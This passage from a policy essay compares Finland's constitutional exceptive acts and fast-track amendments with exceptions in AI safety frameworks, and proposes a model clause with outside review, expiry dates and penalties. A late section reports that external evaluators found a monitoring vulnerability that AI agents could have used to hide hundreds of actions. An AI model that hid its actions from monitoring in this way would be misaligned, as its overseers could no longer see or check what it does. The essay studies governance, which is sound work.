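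Parliament needs a special majority to pass an exceptive act but, according to Anckar, can repeal one by simple majority because it does not have the rank of constitutional law. To widen the exception, parliament must go through the demanding procedure again. The legal scholar Paavo Kastari compared an exceptive act to a hole in the constitution that closes if the act expires and can be reopened only by special majority.

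### Hundreds of exceptions

Despite these requirements, Finland routinely made exceptions. Anckar reports that parliament passed 768 laws by the constitutional procedure between 1919 and 1974, and that 657 of them were exceptive acts, or almost 12 a year. Most of these took the urgent route. In 1945, when the country was recovering from war, 27 percent of all new laws went through the constitutional procedure. By the 1980s, use of the procedure had fallen to about the prewar level of seven laws a year.

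The main reason was that the constitution protected private property very strictly. About two-thirds of the exceptive acts that interfered with fundamental rights restricted property rights. Parliament used exceptive acts to settle tenant farmers' claims to land, compensate people for war damage, and find land for refugees from areas ceded to the Soviet Union. Left-wing parties wanted to weaken the protection of property in the constitution itself and right-wing parties refused, but they could often agree on a particular exception.

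The five-sixths vote measures agreement rather than urgency. If nearly every party wants a law that the constitution forbids, the law will pass whether or not waiting would do any harm. US agencies have a similar problem with short statutory deadlines. When a rule often gets in the way of ordinary government, officials will often use its exception, even if the exception is hard to invoke.

The high threshold also seems to have made politicians less careful about giving reasons. Anckar cites Teuvo Pohjolainen's study of all the exceptive acts from 1919 to 1978, which found that official documents gave no reason for using the special procedure in 62 percent of cases. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee received fewer than a third of the acts that infringed fundamental rights. The officials who drafted a bill often decided that it needed an exception, and parliament rarely objected. By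 contrast, a US agency that claims good cause has to publish its reasons.

In a Finnish parliamentary inquiry that reported in 1974, a majority of 12 wanted to abolish exceptive acts and a minority of 5 defended them. The majority thought that exceptions confused citizens about what the constitution required, made it harder to supervise, and weakened respect for it. The minority answered that a ban would not remove the need for flexibility, so courts would stretch the meaning of the constitution instead, and parliament would lose control over where the limits lay.

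Anckar mostly sides with the minority. He found little evidence that exceptions had damaged public respect for the constitution, and pointed out that nearly all the parties had to agree to them. That is fairly reassuring about property, because owners had parties in parliament that could block a law they opposed, but less so for people who lacked the support of 34 members. Anckar cites a study by Veli-Pekka Viljanen showing that some exceptions in earlier decades severely restricted citizens' political rights. He therefore suggested allowing no exceptions to some rights.

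### The 2018 amendment on private communications

On October 3, 2018, the Finnish parliament voted 178 to 13 to treat a permanent constitutional amendment on the secrecy of private messages as urgent. Until then, the constitution had allowed the authorities to intercept messages in a few situations, such as investigating a crime. The amendment let parliament also permit interception to gather information about military activity or serious threats to national security, even when nobody suspected a crime.

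The work had started three years earlier, when a 2015 Defense Ministry report concluded that most of the planned surveillance of data traffic seemed impossible without changing the constitution. A group of experts began drafting that September and finished a year later. The next election was in April 2019, so by the time of the vote, the ordinary route would have delayed the amendment by only about half a year, plus the time the new parliament needed to consider it.

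The government probably gained more from keeping control of the surveillance laws than from the time it saved. ConstitutionNet's *Finnish lawmakers approve fast-track changes to constitution* (2018) says that the vote let the government pursue these laws before its term ended. Parliament passed them in March 2019, just before the election. Without the fast track, a new government would have had to decide whether it still wanted them.

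The Constitutional Law Committee considered whether there was a reason to hurry. According to a record of the debate published by Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, the committee called the fast route exceptional and said that parliament could use it only with very broad agreement on both the need for an amendment and its content. It thought this case could count as compelling and found no absolute constitutional obstacle. It did not accept that the time already spent ruled out urgency, though a US court might have been more skeptical about the delay.

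The committee also narrowed the proposal. Its report, *Valiokunnan mietintö PeVM 4/2018 vp* (Perustuslakivaliokunta, 2018), rejected a plan to replace the words "investigation of crimes" with a broader phrase about combating crime. The government said the new wording would not change the law, but the committee feared that the wording could later justify more interception because it shifted the emphasis from solving crimes to preventing them. The committee wanted a slower and wider study of that question first, so this change, which had no connection to the intelligence laws, was not rushed through with them.

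The report called for restraint in amending the current constitution, which took effect in 2000, and listed only three earlier amendments to it. The committee had issued two sets of reports on each, one before an election and one after, as the ordinary procedure requires. The 2018 amendment therefore seems to have been the first under the current constitution to skip the wait.

Under the ordinary rule, citizens can take a position on a constitutional change at the election, as Annika Lapintie, a member of parliament, stressed in Kansan Uutiset's *Tiedustelulakien säätämistä ja perustuslain muutosta ei voi kytkeä toisiinsa paketiksi*. Voters did not have that chance in 2018, and the amendment has no end date. If they had disliked it, a new parliament would have needed the full constitutional procedure to repeal it, whereas it could have repealed an exceptive act by simple majority.

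Thirty years earlier, Anckar had proposed a sensible way to avoid this. He wanted parliament to use the fast route for exceptions and keep the slow one for changes to basic constitutional principles. An urgent problem would then justify an exception, but a permanent change would still have to go before the voters.

### A one-year law that will last more than four

Finland's border law shows how well an end date works when parliament can renew the measure. The government accused Russia of pressuring Finland by encouraging migrants to cross the border. On July 12, 2024, parliament passed a law that lets the government, in cooperation with the President, restrict the reception of asylum applications. International IDEA's *Parliament approves emergency measures to restrict reception of asylum seekers* (2024) notes that the law makes exceptions for children, people with disabilities and especially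 vulnerable migrants.

Finland's law on instrumentalised entry conflicts with the constitution, so parliament passed it as an exceptive act. Eduskunta's *Parliament passes legislation to combat instrumentalised entry* (2024) explains that such acts may make only very limited exceptions, and only for compelling reasons. The law was to last one year. Even the fast route took some time, as the government had published an outline in March, according to Bloomberg's *Finland passed deportation law to stop migrants at Russia border* (2024).

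Parliament has since extended the law twice. The first extension, in June 2025, ran to the end of 2026, as Eduskunta's *Parliament approved Border Security Act by 168–29 vote* (2025) reports. The second, in November 2026, runs to the end of 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Rajalaki sai jatkoa* (2026).

The last column of the table gives the number of supporters who would have had to switch their votes for each measure to fail.

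| Vote | For | Against | Switches needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private communications, October 2018 | 178 | 13 | 19 |
| Border law, July 2024 | 167 | 31 | 3 |
| First extension, June 2025 | 168 | 29 | 4 |
| Second extension, November 2026 | 170 | 19 | 13 |

In 2024, three members could have stopped the law. By 2026, the government had a much wider margin. Opposition may have fallen because members became more convinced of the threat, or because they had grown used to the law. Absences explain part of the drop, since six members of the Greens and the Left Alliance, which opposed the extension, were away. But the extension would have passed easily even if all six had voted against it.

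The extensions have also become longer. The law first had a term of one year, then was extended by about 17 months, and then by two more years. If it runs to the end of 2028, a law that parliament called temporary will have been in force for almost four and a half years. The ordinary route would have delayed it for less time, a little under three years, until after the election due in spring 2027.

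The end dates still forced the law's supporters to win five votes for every vote against on two further occasions, and 34 members could have ended it each time. Without end dates, the law would have stayed in force until a majority repealed it, as a US interim final rule does until the agency acts. An end date is a much stronger limit when renewing a law is as hard as passing it.

The latest extension weakens this check because it carries the law well past the election, and the new parliament will not have to vote on it until late 2028. If Anckar's account of exceptive acts still holds, a simple majority could repeal the law sooner, but someone would have to propose it. An end date a few months after the election would have made the new members decide whether to extend the law, and given voters back some of the influence they lost in 2024.

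Short terms can also tempt lawmakers to seek more exceptions. Anckar describes exceptive acts that transferred parliament's powers to the government, usually for a short period. These made an average of 3.5 exceptions to the right to property, compared with 1.5 for other exceptive acts that restricted that right. The share of exceptive acts on fundamental rights that extended, changed or cancelled an earlier one also rose, from 16 percent in the 1930s to 47 percent in 1978–1985. Some of these acts narrowed or ended an exception, so the share overstates renewals, but it suggests that many exceptions did not lapse on their own.

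### When a minority refuses

In April 2026 the veto stopped the government's plan to amend the same section of the constitution again before the 2027 election. A Justice Ministry working group, appointed in December 2024, had set out the changes in Oikeusministeriö's *Perustuslain 10 §:n tarkistaminen* (2026). The changes would open the way for intelligence work inside people's homes and for police to gather intelligence on serious organized crime without a specific suspicion.

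The Social Democrats, whose votes the government needed to reach five-sixths, refused to treat the amendment as urgent. Demokraatti's *SDP torjui kiireellisen käsittelyn* (2026) reports that they agreed the section needed work and that the authorities needed adequate powers against Russian espionage, but objected to the procedure. Their parliamentary group leader, Tytti Tuppurainen, saw no compelling need so close to an election, and said the government could have brought the proposal earlier if it was so urgent.

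She also objected that the laws setting out the new powers would not reach parliament until the autumn. If parliament had approved the amendment first, it would have left the government free to write those laws as it wished. In 2018, parliament had been able to consider the amendment and the intelligence laws together.

Within a week, Heikki Vestman of the National Coalition Party, who chairs the Constitutional Law Committee, offered to meet this demand. In *Kokoomuksen Vestman* (Kokoomuksen eduskuntaryhmä, 2026), a statement from his party's parliamentary group, he said the committee could delay its report until the autumn so that parliament could see all the bills at the same time. He complained that the Social Democrats had not raised the point during a year of joint preparation, and argued that the election was no closer than it had been in 2018.

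This was a good use of a veto. The Social Democrats asked what the exception was for, whether the government had caused the hurry itself, and what it would do with the power. US courts ask much the same questions about good cause, but the Social Democrats asked them before the measure took effect, when they could still block it. In *Mack Trucks*, by contrast, the truck makers won only after the rule had been in force for months.

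The dispute also shows how one exception makes the next easier to defend. Vestman's argument about timing relied on what parliament had done in 2018. The committee had described that case as exceptional, but eight years later its chair could cite the timetable as a precedent.

In a real emergency, a party with enough seats could veto an urgent measure to win a concession on something else, and the country would have to wait for an election. The 2024 border law passed with only two votes to spare, which should alarm anyone who thinks it was necessary. Court review afterwards avoids this danger because the measure can take effect first. The five-sixths rule therefore works better for changes that can usually wait a few months than for emergencies such as floods.

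### Who decides whether the reason is good enough

Finland's weakest safeguard is its check on the reason for an exception. The Constitutional Law Committee gives opinions on whether bills comply with the constitution and human rights treaties, but its members are politicians from the same parliament that votes on them. In 2024 the committee approved the use of an exceptive act for the border law by 15 votes to 2, or 88 percent in favor, close to the 84 percent in the full parliament.

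The legal argument may have persuaded members, so the similarity does not prove that they voted along party lines. But Demokraatti's *Perustuslaki ei ole itsemurhasopimus* (2026) reports that the decision is central to strong criticism of the committee, and raises the question of whether the committee has become a political tool of the government. Vestman, who belongs to the prime minister's party, denies this. He also rejects the idea that a constitutional court would make such disputes easier to settle.

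An outside reviewer would matter most for people who cannot vote, such as the asylum seekers whom Finland's border law mainly affects. Bloomberg reported that the law conflicts with the constitution and with international agreements to accept asylum applications at the border. A five-sixths vote in parliament can authorize an exception to the constitution, but it cannot release Finland from those agreements.

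## How could an exception in an AI safety framework be narrowed or reviewed?

A developer could narrow the exception in its safety framework by listing in advance the facts that trigger it, taking the decision to use it away from the executives who want to launch, and having it expire unless an outside reviewer agrees to extend it. Most of these measures already appear in some company's policy or in a published proposal, though no developer seems to have combined them. They would achieve little if the developer could rewrite its framework whenever the exception was too strict, so amendments need the same limits.

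### A model clause

The clause below combines these limits. Its time limits and other numbers are only suggestions.

A framework could let a company relax a required safeguard on only two grounds. The first is an emergency in which a government agency has confirmed in writing that severe harm is happening or imminent, and the company cannot reduce the harm as much while keeping the safeguard. The second is that the public can already use a rival's model, and repeated tests show that it gives the same dangerous help that the safeguard blocks. On this second ground, the company's own model must stay within a total risk limit that the company published before the rival's release. Lost sales, a shrinking lead and the company's own launch dates would not be grounds. Before relaxing the safeguard, the company would record its evidence, the alternatives it considered, the risk it expects to add,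 and the facts that would end the exception early. A majority of the directors who hold no executive post would have to approve. The exception would cover one safeguard, one model and a stated group of users, and could never cover releasing a model's weights or relaxing the measures that keep a model under the company's control. The company would publish the decision and its reasons the same day, but put details that would help an attacker in a confidential annex, which an outside reviewer appointed in advance would receive in full. The reviewer would publish a finding on whether the company met these conditions, given what it knew at the time, before a rival exception starts or within 30 days after an emergency exception starts. An emergency exception would end after 45 days and a rival exception after 180. A renewal would need new evidence, the same approval and the reviewer's agreement,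 and could not last longer than the original. If the company did not meet the conditions, it would have to restore the safeguard within two days, and then could not release a more capable model for three times as many days as the exception lasted. Any change to the framework that weakens a safeguard, a definition or these rules would need the same evidence, approval and prior review, and 90 days' public notice.

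### Why the terms are there

Someone outside the company can check each ground for an exception, as the Army Corps could measure the Missouri against its levees. OpenAI's current clause instead relies on the company's own finding that a rival is dangerous and that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework as a whole does not commit OpenAI to any particular safety practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing optional wording with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". One of its examples is Anthropic's statement that it "may" consult outside experts, which could be replaced with a list of conditions that require consultation.

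A government agency has to confirm an emergency so that the company cannot declare one by itself. The other conditions are still needed because the agency might be slow or might want the model for its own purposes.

The argument for a competitor exception applies only to dangerous help that people could get from the competitor instead. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, probably increase with the number of users. A second chatbot that gives such advice harms additional people, even if a competitor's chatbot already gives it.

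A published risk limit stops a developer from judging its model only against the latest careless release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. To keep small increases in risk from adding up, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they consider how much risk one more openly released model adds.

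Few outsiders could apply such a limit today. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if a developer does not state its maximum risk, its choice of safeguards defines that limit implicitly, which makes it hard to examine.

The company should also state the added risk as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

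OpenAI already produces part of the written evidence the clause requires. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. For a competitor exception, one such condition would be that the competitor has repaired its filters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that can produce such documents for ordinary training can also produce them for an exception.

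Non-executive directors are less likely than executives to have promised the launch to customers, but they may own shares, and they depend on executives for information. Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports helps reduce that dependence by collecting internal criticism of each report and sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a company sends an exception to its directors, it should include the staff's objections.

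The exception's scope is limited because safeguards work differently in different settings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A rival's public chatbot has no useful bearing on whether a company should monitor its own agents during training. The ban on releasing weights exists because nobody can recall a copy after the exception ends.

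Same-day publication matters because the exception is short. If a developer took the 30 days that OpenAI allows itself to publish changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, the public might not learn of a 45-day exception until two-thirds of it had passed. Some secrecy is still necessary, and Anthropic's rule for redactions in its public Risk Reports is a good model for the annex. Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

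An outside review can take place before a company uses a competitor exception, because the competitor's model will probably remain available for months and waiting 30 days mostly costs the company sales. Anthropic similarly wants to work toward having outside reviewers finish before its board and the trust consider a Risk Report, and says it may require this later.

The expected penalty for falsely claiming an emergency has to exceed what the company gains. Suppose each day of the exception gives the company one day's head start, and the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of recognizing an unjustified claim. If the penalty were one day for each day gained, the company would lose half a day on average and keep the other half. With a three-day penalty, it would lose 1.5 days on average, more than the day it gained. An honest company with a 10 percent chance of an unfavorable finding would lose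 only 0.3 days on average for each day it used the exception.

The period starts on the day of the finding, so the company cannot avoid it by claiming it had planned its next release for later anyway. But the penalty has little effect if the company had nothing to release in that period. A sum of money held by a third party would be a useful addition.

### An attack that calls for an unreleased model

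Suppose criminals are using an unknown software flaw to shut down hospitals in several cities. A developer has an unreleased model that can find and fix such flaws, but its filters against criminal hacking need six more weeks of work. A government cybersecurity agency confirms the attack in writing.

The company must first consider whether its own engineers could run the model and send the repairs to the hospitals. If they could do this quickly enough, the clause blocks an early release, because the company can help without relaxing the safeguard for anyone outside the company.

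If the hospitals' security teams have to use the model on systems they cannot share with the company, the clause lets the company give those teams access before the filters are finished. The company still has to monitor their use. It cannot launch the model publicly, because other customers would not help stop the attack and some might use the model for other attacks.

The directors could approve this by telephone the same day. The company would publish the name of the model, the safeguard it had relaxed, the kind of users who had access and the end date. It would keep the details of the flaw in the annex until the hospitals had repaired it. If the filters took six weeks as planned, the 45 days would leave three days to spare.

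The ban on releasing weights could do harm if a hospital network had cut itself off from the internet and needed its own copy of the model. The company could instead send engineers with a computer that they kept under their control, but this would be slower. The delay seems acceptable, since a stolen copy could outlast the attack by years.

### A rival whose safeguards are unknown

Suppose a rival launches a powerful model without publishing a safety report. The company wants to remove its own filter against requests about biological weapons because it suspects that the rival has almost no safeguards.

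The missing report does not justify an exception. The company has to test the rival's model or find someone else's tests of it. If the model consistently refuses the dangerous requests, or the results are ambiguous, the company keeps the filter.

If repeated tests show that a rival's model readily gives the help that a company's filter blocks, the company may ask the reviewer to approve an exception for that filter. The company must show that its model would still stay within its published risk limit, given that it may have many more users than the rival's. The tests reveal almost nothing about how the rival protects its model weights, so the company cannot use them to justify weakening its own security.

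Testing the rival's model again just before the decision also matters, because the rival may repair a faulty filter within days. If it does, the 30-day review will have stopped the company from removing a filter that had become useful again. If it doesn't, the company will have kept a nearly useless filter for a month, which may annoy some biologists but is a much smaller mistake than helping someone build a weapon.

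### A promised launch date

A chief executive tells a conference in January that a new model will go on sale on March 1. In February, the company's staff say the model's safeguards will not be ready until mid-April. Customers have made plans, the share price may fall, and a rival is about to launch a similar product.

The clause blocks the launch because none of these facts justifies an exception. The company created the urgency itself, as Navistar did in *Mack Trucks*. The company can postpone the launch, or sell a version without the dangerous capabilities if it can make one. Customers who had planned to switch can keep using the older model.

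The approval rule also prevents the executive who promised the date from judging whether missing it is an emergency. If a real attack began on February 20, the company could use the emergency exception to help the defenders, but everyone else would still have to wait until the safeguards were finished.

### Secret evidence and irreversible harm

A company might object that it can rarely get good evidence about its rivals, and secrecy does make restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing companies that share the risk of a disaster. In one result, evenly matched companies both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, and both race beyond that point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder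 to sustain.

A reviewer trusted by several companies could learn more about each one than its competitors could. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a reviewer could tell one company whether another's safeguards were weaker without revealing how those safeguards worked. Homewood and colleagues add that published reviews are particularly useful because some companies define acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors.

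This does not fully answer the objection, because the most careless rival may refuse to take part. When uncertainty remains, the clause keeps the safeguard in place, so a careful company could lose customers to a secretive one for a long time.

A more serious objection is that review may come after irreversible harm. An expiry date limits how long the added risk lasts. In the earlier example, one developer that removed its safeguards added 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm. Over 45 days, it would add about 0.02 points if the risk were spread evenly through the year. But attackers might rush to use the model before the exception ended, and a single successful attack could cause irreversible harm.

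The prior review largely solves this problem for a competitor exception. In an emergency, waiting may also cause irreversible harm, so no procedure removes the problem. Giving access only to the people fighting the attack probably protects the public more than any later finding could.

### Who could carry out the review

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic already have some of the power needed to narrow or review an exception. GovAI suggests Anthropic could go further by requiring board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. But directors who approve an exception should not be the only people who review it.

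Outside reviewers are independent of the decision but often depend on the company for access or money. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. Under such terms, a company could block a reviewer from publishing a finding that it had invented an emergency.

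Evaluators working inside a company can learn much more than those outside it. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

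The terms of that pilot were still too weak for reviewing an exception. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. They expected more openness in future evaluations.

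Anthropic's written rules for external reviewers are better. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but may otherwise publish their concerns about a report or about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

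It is difficult to find a reviewer who meets these standards and understands the models. Homewood and colleagues compare several kinds of reviewer and rate AI evaluation firms highly for technical knowledge, but find that these firms have no experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of such reviews but know little about frontier AI. The two kinds of firm could work together, but this would cost more and might make it unclear who was responsible for a mistake. For an exception that lasts only weeks, the AI company would have to sign the contracts and arrange secure access long before it needed them.

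Auditors want to keep large clients, so a company should not be able to replace a reviewer after an unfavorable finding. Appointing the reviewer for a fixed term and paying them in advance would help. Even without these protections, auditors have some reason to be honest because they care about their reputations.

Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures could not replace a review of an exception, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedural commitments but not whether the results were good. Someone reviewing an exception would have to determine both whether the directors voted and whether the emergency was real.

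Employees are another check. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report suspected violations anonymously. Its non-disparagement agreements are not allowed to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. But Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success.

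### What regulators could enforce

Most of these reviewers can only publish criticism, but a regulator can impose penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes materially false statements about following it. The Act does not require an outside audit. If a state required one, the auditors could check the company's evidence and would not need the company's permission to publish a finding.

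A company should put the model clause in its legally required framework as well as its voluntary policy, because it might escape a penalty for breaking a clause that appears only in the voluntary policy. OpenAI's competitor clause is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, not in the framework it wrote for the California law.

Regulators could also take action over a developer's false statements. Homewood and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers among those that may cover AI developers. A regulator using such powers would need a specific statement to test. "Our staff tested the rival's model on March 3 and it answered these requests" is much easier to check than "We judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise." This is another reason to require written evidence on the day of the decision.

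The threat of legal action could also make companies more guarded. Homewood and colleagues note that a review could help establish negligence in court if it showed that a company knew of a danger and did not respond properly. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write as little as possible. Under the clause, however, a company could not use the exception without written evidence, so writing less would not help it launch.

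### Why amendments need the same limits

A developer can avoid an exception's conditions by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Adding conditions to the exception would only make a rewrite more attractive.

This is the best objection to a strict exception, and it is the reason for the last term of the model clause. If a weakening amendment needs the same evidence, approval and review as an exception, plus 90 days' notice, the company gains nothing by amending the framework to deal with a temporary problem. An emergency exception with one renewal would cover those 90 days, so the company could respond immediately while everyone else had time to consider whether the safeguard should change permanently.

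The limits have to cover definitions, because a company can weaken a rule without rewording it by deciding that fewer models count as dangerous. They should not delay amendments that only strengthen safeguards. A company should also be able to replace one safeguard with another at once if the reviewer agrees the new one protects people equally well. If a safeguard turns out to be useless, keeping it for another 90 days is a tolerable burden.

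Anthropic accepts a mild version of this principle for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It says it will strive to avoid making a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. But Anthropic judges its own reasons for changing a goal, and the goals are not binding.

The rule about amendments also covers changes to itself, to stop a board from deleting it and then changing everything else. But a company can ignore a policy it wrote. A contract with major customers or a provision in the company's charter would be harder to discard. Legislators could also require public notice before a developer weakens its framework. California requires a developer to publish an important change, with reasons, within 30 days of making it, so the public may learn of the change after it has taken effect.

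OpenAI could adopt such limits in its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. It could still abandon the new framework later, but 90 days' notice would give employees time to object, customers time to reconsider their contracts, and regulators time to ask questions while the old safeguards were still in place.
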